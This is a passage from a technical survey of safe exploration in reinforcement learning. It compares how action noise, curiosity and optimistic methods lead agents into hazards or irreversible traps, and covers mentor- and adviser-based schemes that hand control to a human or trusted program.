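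$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

In Q-learning, the target uses the best next action. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent really takes next, including the random ones.

Along the edge, the best next action is another step to the right. A fall therefore lowers Q-learning's estimate for "down", which the best policy never takes, and leaves the estimate for the path at −13, as if there were no noise. Under Sarsa, the next action is "down" once in 40 steps, and the 100-point penalty counts against the step before it. This adds an average penalty of 2.5 points for each square along the edge, or 25 for all ten. Walking one row higher takes only two extra steps, and the agent must then make two bad moves in a row to fall. Its chance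 of falling drops from 24% to about 3% per episode. Most of the remaining risk is on the starting square, which is next to the cliff whichever path the agent takes.

With ε = 0.1, the textbook's Sarsa agent learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collected more reward per episode than the Q-learning agent, even though Q-learning had found the policy that is better without noise. If ε falls gradually to zero, both agents end up following the cliff edge, which is safe once the noise is gone. The harm comes from adding noise to a plan that works only when executed exactly. A baseline policy that people have only watched without noise may have the same weakness.

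The whisky and gold task by Leike and colleagues also tests whether an agent accounts for its own action noise. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin and 5 more if it drinks a flask of whisky on the way, which raises its ε to 0.9. Leike and colleagues trained the same deep learning agent with Q-learning and with Sarsa. The Q-learning version drank the whisky and then moved mostly at random, because it valued its position after drinking as if it could still walk straight to the gold. The Sarsa version learned to go around the flask.

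### Hazards near and far

The cliff is the worst case for noise because a single wrong step causes an accident. Suppose instead that an agent passes ten places in each episode where a hazard lies k wrong steps away. If noise produces each of those steps with probability 0.025, and the ordinary policy corrects any wrong step immediately, noise causes about 10 × 0.025^k accidents per episode. An explorer that deliberately visits each hazard and learns from one visit causes at most ten accidents in total, whatever the value of k.

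| Wrong steps to the hazard | Accidents from noise in 10,000 episodes | Episodes until noise has caused ten accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 40 |
| 2 | 63 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 64,000 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.6 million |
| 5 | 0.001 | 102 million |

Over 10,000 episodes, action noise causes far more accidents than deliberate exploration when the hazard is one step away, and far fewer when it is four or five steps away. The two methods cause equal numbers of accidents at a distance between two and three steps. Over ten episodes, noise causes fewer accidents at every distance if the deliberate explorer tries all ten hazards in that time. Noise is therefore safer for distant hazards or short trials, but not when an agent runs for a long time with hazards beside its path.

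Researchers report harm both per episode and over the whole of training. For example, *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) gives the average cost of an episode and the "cost regret", which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that neither figure distinguishes many brief violations from one long one. They show two paths past a forbidden zone with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three in a row. They consider the long violation more harmful and less informative, because an agent can learn where the boundary is by crossing it briefly.

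Their own measure takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, divides it by the episode's length, and averages the worst cases over training. This suits harms that grow with exposure, such as driving above a speed limit. It would be misleading on the cliff, where every fall is a single unsafe step, so an agent that fell in a quarter of its episodes throughout training would still get a low score.

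### Wear on real robots

On a robot, noise can do damage even if no single action is dangerous. Robots usually choose forces or positions from a continuous range, and dithering then means adding a fresh random number to every command:

$$a_t=\mu(s_t)+\epsilon_t,\qquad \epsilon_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here μ(s) is the command the policy would give without noise. Because the draws are independent, the difference between consecutive draws has variance 2σ², twice that of the noise. A robot that should hold still receives pushes one way and then the other, many times a second.

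Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried random action noise on a humanoid robot that moves its flexible neck with four tendons. They had to stop the run early because the rapid changes in commands were damaging the tendons, and friction would eventually have broken them. Every command stayed within the system's limits of 10 to 40 newtons per tendon. The damage came from the sequence of commands, which limits on individual actions do not control.

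Their remedy, which builds on an older method called state-dependent exploration, replaces the fresh random number with a random function of the robot's state. The agent draws the function's parameters at random and keeps them for n steps, so it deviates in the same way whenever it returns to the same state, and its movements vary smoothly. With n = 1 this is ordinary noise, and with n equal to the length of the episode the agent keeps one function throughout. After two hours of training, the method controlled the neck about as precisely as an existing controller that engineers had built from a model of the robot. A four-legged robot learned to walk in about eight hours of interaction, and a model car learned to drive around a track in less than half an hour.

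In simulation, the smoothest exploration earned the lowest return. Raffin and colleagues measured jerkiness on a scale from 0, for constant commands, to 100, for commands that jump from one limit to the other at every step. A four-legged walker scored 5.1 with ordinary noise and earned an average return of 3,394. Redrawing the function every eight steps lowered the jerkiness to 3.9, with a similar return of 3,459. Holding the function fixed for the whole episode lowered the jerkiness to 2.6 but reduced the return to 3,044.

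### Smoother noise travels further

Engineers can also smooth the noise by making each random number depend on earlier ones. They describe such noise by its colour, β, which sets how fast its power S falls as the frequency f rises:

$$S(f)\propto f^{-\beta}$$

*White* noise (β = 0) is independent at every step, while *pink* noise (β = 1) and *red* noise (β = 2) drift slowly. In *Fade to...Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) compared 49 schedules that kept the noise colour fixed or changed it during training, and also tested state-dependent exploration. They used four simulated tasks: reaching for a point with a robot arm, pushing a block, picking up and placing a block, and turning a block in a robot hand. They ran every combination with 30 random seeds, for a total of 6,000 training runs.

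They measured jerk from three successive commands, as the average of

$$\left\lVert a_t-2a_{t-1}+a_{t-2}\right\rVert^2$$

For independent noise with variance v, this comes to v + 4v + v = 6v per motor. For slowly drifting noise, the three noise terms nearly cancel. Over whole training runs, pink noise produced 53% as much jerk as white noise, and red noise produced 32% as much.

The effect on learning was much smaller. Red noise learned somewhat faster than white noise on average, but most of the gain came from the reaching task, where the average success rate during training rose from 55% to 66%. In the pick-and-place task, 15 of the 48 coloured schedules learned significantly more slowly than white noise. López and Cruz suggest that slow noise may keep the gripper open or closed too long for the agent to discover a grasp. No schedule ended with a significantly higher success rate than white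 noise. The colour at the end of training made no difference to learning, but finishing with red instead of white noise cut the jerk by 40% to 51%, depending on the task. López and Cruz therefore recommend fading towards red noise.

State-dependent exploration learned most slowly in these tests, which seems to contradict the earlier results. The tests are weak evidence of how well the method can perform, though, because López and Cruz redrew its random function only once per episode. In the simulations by Raffin and colleagues, that setting earned less reward than redrawing every eight steps in all four tasks.

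These experiments were all simulated, and López and Cruz calculated jerk from the commands, so nobody has yet confirmed that red noise reduces wear on a physical arm. They also didn't count collisions, although one of their measurements suggests that collisions matter. When noise alone drove the arm for 50 steps, the gripper got on average 24.5 cm away from its starting point with white noise, 47 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. Red noise may put less strain on the motors, but it carries the arm two and a half times as far as white noise, which could make it hit a shelf or a person.

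Before commands are clipped to the robot's limits, coloured noise has the same distribution at any single step as white noise. A designer who checks only how far each command departs from the policy's own would therefore see no difference between them. For an arm in a crowded workspace, how far the noise moves it may matter more than how much it jerks.

Coloured noise carries the agent further, but it isn't deep exploration because it doesn't steer the agent towards places where there is something to learn, as the methods of Osband and colleagues do. On the seven squares, where "right" is the same action everywhere, an agent that holds one random action for three steps reaches the right end half the time. The effect of the diver's buttons changes from square to square, so holding one button gives her the same (1/2)^N chance of success as pressing buttons at random. Coloured noise can therefore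 take an agent some of the distance that a committed plan would, with some of the same risk, but without the exponential gain in learning.

### Curiosity and competence

A deep explorer's safety depends heavily on what it aims for. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, studied this with agents that learn a model of their world and receive no outside reward while they explore. Their grid contains lava, which kills the agent and ends the episode, and ice, on which the agent slips at random. They measured safe exploration by the number of states each agent discovered per death.

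They compared three motives. An agent that seeks *novelty* prefers states it has rarely visited. An agent that seeks *information gain* prefers actions that should change its model of the world the most. Both are forms of curiosity. The third motive, *empowerment*, stands for competence, and rewards the agent for being where its actions make a difference:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{\omega}\, I(S';A\mid s)$$

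I measures how much knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about the next state S′, and ω is the probability distribution over actions that maximizes I. On ordinary floor, the agent's three actions (moving forward, turning left and turning right) lead to three different results, so empowerment is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. Where the agent slips the same way whichever action it takes, empowerment is zero.

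In runs of 10,000 steps, the agent that sought information gain explored most thoroughly but often died. It kept returning to the ice, trying to learn to predict it, which is impossible, and slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never died, because it never left its starting state. An agent given the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid, avoided the ice after recognising it as uncontrollable, and made more discoveries per death. A more complex agent that learned from images over a million steps showed the same pattern less clearly.

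The simpler agents always took the action they rated best, so their deaths came from coherent plans with a badly chosen goal, not from random actions. The 2016 warning describes this kind of accident. The empowerment agent was just as coherent and entirely safe, but it learned almost nothing. Mantiuk and colleagues didn't include an epsilon-greedy agent, so their counts don't show whether action noise would have caused more deaths or fewer.

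Curiosity-driven exploration can be worse than random behaviour even for learning. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), agents explored a world in which some cells change unpredictably. A curiosity method from 1991 that rewards large prediction errors failed completely, because the unpredictable cells keep producing them. A second curiosity method from the same year ended with an average model error of 2.94, against 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. *Curiosity-Critic* adds that random movement would do much worse in a maze, where it would rarely reach the parts worth learning about.

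A designer can also treat surprise as a reason for caution. The driving agent in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares the next state it predicted with the one it observes. It earns no reward for the difference C. Instead, the difference lowers the level of risk at which a safety mechanism intervenes:

$$\tau_t=\tau_{\max}-\rho(C_t)\,(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})$$

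The function ρ rescales recent surprise. If the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.8 and ρ runs from 0 to 1, the agent accepts a risk of up to 0.8 on a familiar road but only 0.2 in a situation that the model predicts very badly. The agent is therefore most careful in the situations that a curious agent would most want to explore.

### Counting unsafe states

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) comes closest to a direct test. It reports how often agents with different exploration methods entered dangerous states in two simulated worlds. One is a grid with five islands, where the agent has to jump over dangerous squares to get from one island to the next. The other is a platform game in which a bad jump makes failure unavoidable some time before the agent lands. Moves have partly random results in both.

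They tested epsilon-greedy exploration against two coherent methods. R-Max, the optimistic algorithm that the 2016 warning also criticised, explores the whole world. MBIE, short for model-based interval estimation, follows the best plan that its margins of error allow, much like UCRL2, and therefore explores only places that might lie on a good route to the goal. The average number of unsafe states was:

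| Method | Island grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |

MBIE entered about a tenth as many unsafe states as epsilon-greedy in both worlds. R-Max entered more than five times as many as epsilon-greedy on the islands, but fewer in the platform game. These figures suggest that coherent exploration is neither safe nor dangerous in itself. MBIE entered few unsafe states because it didn't explore anything that couldn't help it reach the goal, and that included most of the hazards.

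The test favours MBIE in one respect. All the agents knew the rewards in advance, so they knew which states were dangerous and had to learn only where their actions would take them. An optimistic agent that doesn't know what lava does may well walk into it to find out. Roderick and colleagues also gave every method information about which situations are similar, which reduced trial and error.

Roderick and colleagues then restricted agents to provably safe actions. The agents started with a small set of states known to be safe and extended it by analogy, using what they learned there to judge similar situations. None of the restricted agents entered an unsafe state, including those that used epsilon-greedy and R-Max, so the exploration method affected only efficiency. Roderick and colleagues' own method, which extends the safe set mainly toward the goal, wasted far fewer steps than the others.

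MBIE and R-Max are optimistic methods and don't draw random hypotheses. Few experiments compare dithering with posterior sampling and count safety violations. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) comes close. It compares an epsilon-greedy network with posterior sampling from an ensemble of ten, over five runs each. The epsilon-greedy agent did worse at first because it tried bad moves at random, then quickly learned a crude strategy and later became unstable. The ensemble improved more steadily and found a more sensible policy. But the paper measured reward and the number of exploratory actions rather than safety violations, and the only penalty for a bad move was lower reward.

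*Leave no Trace* (2017) counted robot resets, but compared optimistic and pessimistic ways of interpreting a single ensemble. On a small grid, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently, while in tasks with continuous movement the choice barely changed the number of resets. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* warns that both optimism and posterior sampling can break constraints many times during learning, even with good regret bounds. It also describes posterior sampling as little studied in constrained problems.

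A fair test would run an epsilon-greedy agent and a posterior-sampling agent in the same environment, with some hazards one step from the baseline policy's path and others many steps away. It would report accidents separately for the first few episodes and for the whole run. Otherwise, a researcher could make either method look safer by moving the hazards or by choosing when to stop counting.

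## Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent that falls off the cliff goes back to the start, and a diver who sets off the bomb dives again in the next episode, so researchers can count accidents over thousands of episodes. A crashed helicopter can't be reset, so it matters much more whether exploration ever leads to a crash.

### The assumption behind the proofs

Most proofs that an algorithm learns efficiently assume the agent can recover from its mistakes, many of them through resets. In the standard episodic setting, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, each episode begins in a new starting state that doesn't depend on what the agent did before. The regret bounds for posterior sampling and StepMix use this setting, so in those proofs an agent that wrecks a robot loses at most the reward from the rest of that episode.

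Other proofs need no resets but assume an ergodic world. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define this as a world in which some policy eventually leads from any state to any other, or informally one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". This condition is weaker than the one for CUCRL2, which requires every policy to reach every state. Physical systems often fail to meet even the weaker condition because they can break. Moldovan and Abbeel object that researchers present the assumption as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. It remains common, for example in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025), where "communicating" means that the agent can reach every state from every other.

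*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows what goes wrong when mistakes cannot be undone. A *trap* is a state that makes regret grow in proportion to time, whatever the agent does afterwards. Suppose action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, while taking action *b* even once leads to a state where all rewards are 0 forever. In a second world, *a* and *b* are swapped. If both worlds are equally likely, an agent that doesn't know which one it is in falls into the trap half the time. Noise, optimism and posterior sampling fail equally here, because the agent can't learn which world it is in without risking the trap.

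A performance measure can hide the effect of traps if it compares the agent only with the best policy from the agent's current position. An agent at the bottom of a pit with no exit then counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that posterior sampling becomes optimal in this sense, on average, even in environments with traps. The paper's proof that regret measured from the start grows more slowly than time requires the assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

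### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this lenient kind of optimality is dangerous. They consider agents that start once and never reset, in any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π in environment ν, after the history h of everything that has happened before step t, is a weighted average of future rewards:

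$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\;\middle|\;h_{<t}\right],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

The weights γ make distant rewards count for less. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its value approaches the best possible value V* with probability 1:

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\;\to\;0$$

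It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over all steps so far approaches zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making bad excursions forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them approaches zero.

The theorem also needs the *No Heaven* assumption that no sequence of actions in the true environment makes the agent's value approach the maximum of 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not nearly all the time.

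Under these conditions, a strongly optimal agent has to try everything that it keeps getting the chance to try. The proof works by contradiction. Take an agent with a red button and a lamp that turns green infinitely often:

1. Suppose that the agent presses the button under a green lamp only five times in its whole existence.
2. Imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth such press and then gives the maximum reward for ever. A program could simulate this world by adding a counter to the rules of the true one, so the agent has to become optimal there too.
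3. The agent never presses a sixth time, so it sees the same things in both worlds and acts the same way.
4. In the second world, one more press would have a value of 1 whenever the lamp is green. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value eventually stays below 1 by some margin. The gap between the two therefore reappears every time the lamp turns green and never dies away.
5. The agent is therefore not strongly optimal in the second world, which contradicts the premise. The same argument works for any number of presses, so the agent must press infinitely often.
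6. For a plan of several steps, the argument proceeds one step at a time. If the agent carries out the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, the same reasoning applied to the last step shows that it also completes all m.

Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. It covers every plan that a program could carry out, from every recurring situation that a program could recognise. Some of these plans can destroy the agent. If one does so with probability at least p each time it is tried, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With p = 0.01, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000.

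The agent can escape only if the opportunities stop coming, so the theorem states that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a plan of fixed length would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise, it is inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if its own destruction becomes inaccessible. They argue that a capable agent in the real world could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing a great deal of other ability, although they grant that the word doesn't suit a chess program. The definition would also cover an agent that had moved somewhere truly safe, so "incapacitated" is partly an interpretation of the mathematics.

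The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. Either the event happens or opportunities for it become so rare that they no longer take up a fixed share of the agent's time.

### Three agents that meet the condition

Researchers have found few agents that become optimal in all computable environments. Posterior sampling becomes weakly optimal if it uses each sampled environment model for increasingly long periods. BayesExp is also weakly optimal, and it explores in bursts whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time.

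*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, the first strongly optimal agent. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length and is more likely to follow those it expects to yield more information. At each step of an expedition, it decides again whether to continue. If it always had to finish long expeditions, its value would repeatedly drop sharply, and it would no longer be strongly optimal.

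The three researchers conclude in their 2020 paper that all these agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. This holds even where the No Heaven assumption fails, because each agent's way of exploring makes it try everything. It also holds for Inq, even though Inq explores less and less often as it learns. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t, for example, still explores infinitely often, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

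The theorem applies to coherent explorers, but its proof doesn't depend on coherence. These agents are doomed because they are guaranteed to try everything. The theorem gives no estimate of how long they survive.

### How long noise takes to find a trap

Epsilon-greedy exploration with a fixed ε also tries everything in the end. It isn't asymptotically optimal, because it never stops making random moves, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But the result follows from simple arithmetic. If a trap lies at the end of k actions that the agent rates as inferior, noise produces the whole sequence with probability (ε/|A|)^k, where |A| is the number of actions. The average wait is therefore about

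$$\left(\frac{|A|}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k}\text{ attempts}$$

With two actions and ε = 0.1, this is 20^k. The last column below assumes 60 attempts per second, the rate at which Wendl and colleagues' race car receives commands.

| Wrong steps to the trap | Average number of attempts | Time at 60 attempts per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | a third of a second |
| 2 | 400 | 7 seconds |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 15 hours |
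| 10 | about 10¹³ | about 5,400 years |

An agent using posterior sampling could reach the trap ten steps away on its first attempt if it drew a hypothesis that placed a reward there. So for distant traps, the 2016 warning holds over any realistic period of time. But fixed noise offers almost no protection from a trap one or two steps away, as on the cliff. Kosoy observes that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter.

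Noise that fades may never get there. Suppose ε is 1/t at step t, again with two actions. The expected number of times that noise ever produces a particular sequence of two inferior actions is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2t}\cdot\frac{1}{2(t+1)}=\frac14$$

so the agent avoids a trap two steps away with a probability of at least 75%, however long it runs. For ten steps, the expected number is about three in ten billion. A single wrong step still happens infinitely often, so this schedule gives no lasting protection from a trap right beside the agent's path.

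The same fading can stop the agent from learning. Cohen and colleagues point out that with ε = 1/t, an agent may miss features of its environment that it can observe only at ever longer intervals. Suppose that an action has an unusual effect, good or bad, only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances that noise picks the action at those steps are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to one half, so the agent will probably never discover the effect. Slower fading would help here, but not in an environment where such events are rarer still. This difficulty arises in the larger class of environments. In ordinary finite environments where the agent can always recover, epsilon-greedy exploration with suitably fading noise does become optimal.

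### How much the theorem demands

For real systems, the weakest point of the argument is its demand for optimality in *every* computable environment. The second world in the proof, where the sixth press of a button leads to eternal bliss, is computable but absurd. A designer who excludes such worlds no longer has to make the agent press the button. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, accepting that he might be missing out for ever.

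Prior knowledge can rule out hypotheses in the same way. A pilot can learn from physics and other people's accidents what happens when a plane dives into the ground, without trying it. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose designers have given it such knowledge and require it to do well only in worlds consistent with that knowledge. The agent's guarantees then depend on the knowledge being correct, just as SOOPER's guarantees depend on its margins of error.

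Stopping exploration can also be rational. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can choose action 0, which always gives a reward of 1/2, or action 1, which may give nothing for a while and then a reward of 1 at every step. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and a probability of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to the rewards starting at step i. Each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

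At step 0, the chance that action 1 already gives a reward is 1/4. Trying it once, and going back to action 0 if it fails, has a value of

$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875$$

This beats the 0.5 from never trying, so the agent should explore. Now suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that action 1 will never give a reward is now 102/103, and one more try has a value of at most

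$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.9\times0.5+\tfrac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent should therefore choose action 0 from then on, even though action 1 might start to give rewards at step 200. This agent is Bayes-optimal, but it isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues find its behaviour reasonable in view of their theorem.

A Bayes-optimal agent isn't guaranteed to be safe either. Whether it avoids traps or enters them depends on its initial beliefs, and Leike and colleagues note that sufficiently bad beliefs can keep it on almost any bad policy forever. Under the theorem, designers must therefore choose between an agent that will eventually try everything and one that relies on their beliefs about what not to try.

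### Keeping a way back

One response is to explore only where the agent can get back. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy *δ-safe* if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can still get home with probability at least δ. Their example is a skier who avoids a slope that leads into a valley with no lift.

An agent may know that it can return from a certain place without knowing which route to take. Suppose the way back is to the left in one possible world and to the right in another, and a wrong turn is fatal. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works with probability δ across all the worlds the agent considers possible. Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. This condition guarantees safety relative to the agent's beliefs but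 may leave some safe places unexplored.

The agent also has to learn about a place before going there, for example from similar terrain that it can see. In Kosoy's two worlds there are no such clues, so the information has to come from an outside source.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a *mentor*, who may be a person or a trusted program. Their agent, Mentee, usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, given its beliefs about the world. Occasionally it lets the mentor act instead and learns from what happens. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but must avoid the outcomes the designers fear.

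Mentee hands over more often when it expects to learn more. It keeps probabilities for the possible worlds and for the possible policies of the mentor. The information gained from a stretch of mentoring is the KL divergence between these probabilities after and before it. With V^IG for the amount that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, the probability of handing over at the present step is

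$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge1}\frac{1}{m(m+1)}\cdot\frac{q_{m,0}+q_{m,1}+\dots+q_{m,m-1}}{m},\qquad q_{m,k}=\min\left(1,\;\frac{\eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}}{m}\right)$$

where η sets the overall appetite for exploration. (Early on, the sum leaves out stretches that would have begun before the first step.) The fraction 1/(m(m + 1)) limits how much stretches of m steps can contribute. Single steps add at most 1/2 to the probability, stretches of two steps at most 1/6, and stretches of ten steps at most 1/110. Counting stretches that would have begun earlier gives the mentor some chance of completing a long one. Unlike a schedule for ε, this rule depends on what the agent still has to learn and not on the time that has passed.

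Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee handing control to the mentor falls to zero, and that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only finite information, and eventually it has little left to learn from the mentor. By then it can predict the results of following the mentor, so it would change its own plans if they did worse. The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among those Mentee considers, and that its planning horizon doesn't keep growing.

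The guarantee again compares Mentee with the mentor from wherever Mentee is. It can therefore still hold after Mentee falls into a pit, because the mentor would do no better from there. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Mentee can still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief about which action is best. Cohen and colleagues say they have no guarantee of its overall safety.

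The experiments tested Mentee on 10-by-10 grids. Each square held a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than posterior sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its own mentor. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

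A mentor who wandered aimlessly was thus enough to teach the agent where it could safely go. The mentor's behavior was, in effect, random action noise without the fatal actions. The experiment didn't include an epsilon-greedy agent, so it doesn't show whether one would have fallen into the traps sooner or later than an agent using posterior sampling.

### Delegating doubtful actions

Kosoy applies a stricter rule to smaller worlds. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the world and how an adviser would act in it. The agent uses posterior sampling, but before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under *every* hypothesis still on the list. If not, it lets the adviser act.

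This solves the problem with the two worlds. At the first step, the agent can't be sure that either action is safe, so it delegates to the adviser, who takes action a. An adviser in the second world would never take a, so the agent rules out that world and continues alone.

Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability, but the adviser may otherwise be poor. In a world without traps, an adviser who acts at random meets both conditions, and the agent still learns the best policy. If the agent plans about H steps ahead, its total regret grows in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of times it delegates to the adviser grows in proportion to H^(1/4). For H = 10,000, these factors are 1,000 and 10.

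The other factors in the bound are large. One is the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so with ten hypotheses the bound gives no guarantee until H exceeds a million, even if every remaining factor is 1. The agent removes hypotheses once their probability is small enough, so it has a small chance of discarding the true one and then entering a trap. But the bound covers regret from the start, with traps and without resets, and the agent still commits to one hypothesis, which makes its exploration deep.

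### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A real agent hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice, so it can't rely on a finite list. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that receives a new situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. If μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, the agent's chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these chances. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own:

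$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here x_t is the situation, y_t is the agent's action, and π^m is the mentor's policy. Under an ordinary regret bound, the agent can make any number of mistakes as long as their average loss shrinks. Plaut and colleagues instead want the *total* chance of catastrophe to fall to the mentor's level.

If an agent asks a mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps, an adversary can provably bring its chance of catastrophe arbitrarily close to 1 as the number of steps grows. For example, suppose the situations are points on a line that an adversary has cut into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each time it is taken, and 1 in 40,000 on average. If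 the agent asks about 1,000 sections and guesses in the rest, it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times over a million steps. Its chance of survival is then about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

An agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough for ordinary learning methods. Plaut and colleagues also assume *local generalisation*, which means that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually suit a 3.1 mm spot. Their agent learns to predict the mentor's action. It follows its prediction if the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks for help. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each one small. As runs get longer, both the added risk of catastrophe and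 the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero.

Avoiding catastrophe is easy for an agent that achieves nothing, so the 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that it can. They compare the agent on its own path with the mentor on the mentor's path, both from the same start. An agent that falls into a pit at the first step therefore loses reward at every later step, which the comparison in Mentee's guarantee would ignore. If n numbers describe each situation, regret and questions over T steps both grow no faster than about

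$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

With n = 1 and a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 questions, or 3% of the steps. With n = 10, it gives about 530,000, or more than half. An agent with n = 10 would need about 10⁴⁴ steps before the share fell to 1%. These figures leave out constants and other factors. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the number of questions grows only slightly slower than T when n is large, and suggest starting the agent with recorded data so that it asks fewer questions.

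The agent must also reliably recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, which remains a major open problem for learned systems. It must know the class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the mentor must be available whenever the agent asks. Because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers, not from rewards, the theorem guarantees performance close to the mentor's but not better.

### Fear of the unprecedented

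Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, return to the class of all computable environments and make the agent afraid of novelty. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that they could fall as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If it thinks that a situation leads to −L for ever with probability p, the value of that situation is at most

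$$(1-p)\times1-p\,L$$

Whenever the value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent, when acting on its own judgement, is never the first to cause an event that has a short enough description. If the mentors never cause a certain kind of disaster and L is large enough, the agent won't cause it either. Mentee's guarantees, by contrast, don't limit what the agent does on its own judgement. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event, so ten more bits make it about 1,000 times larger.

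To learn from its mentors, the agent also hands them control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for periods that slowly lengthen. It eventually performs about as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing fraction of steps. But this takes a long time. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the schedule in the proof leaves the mentors in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and about 4% after a trillion.

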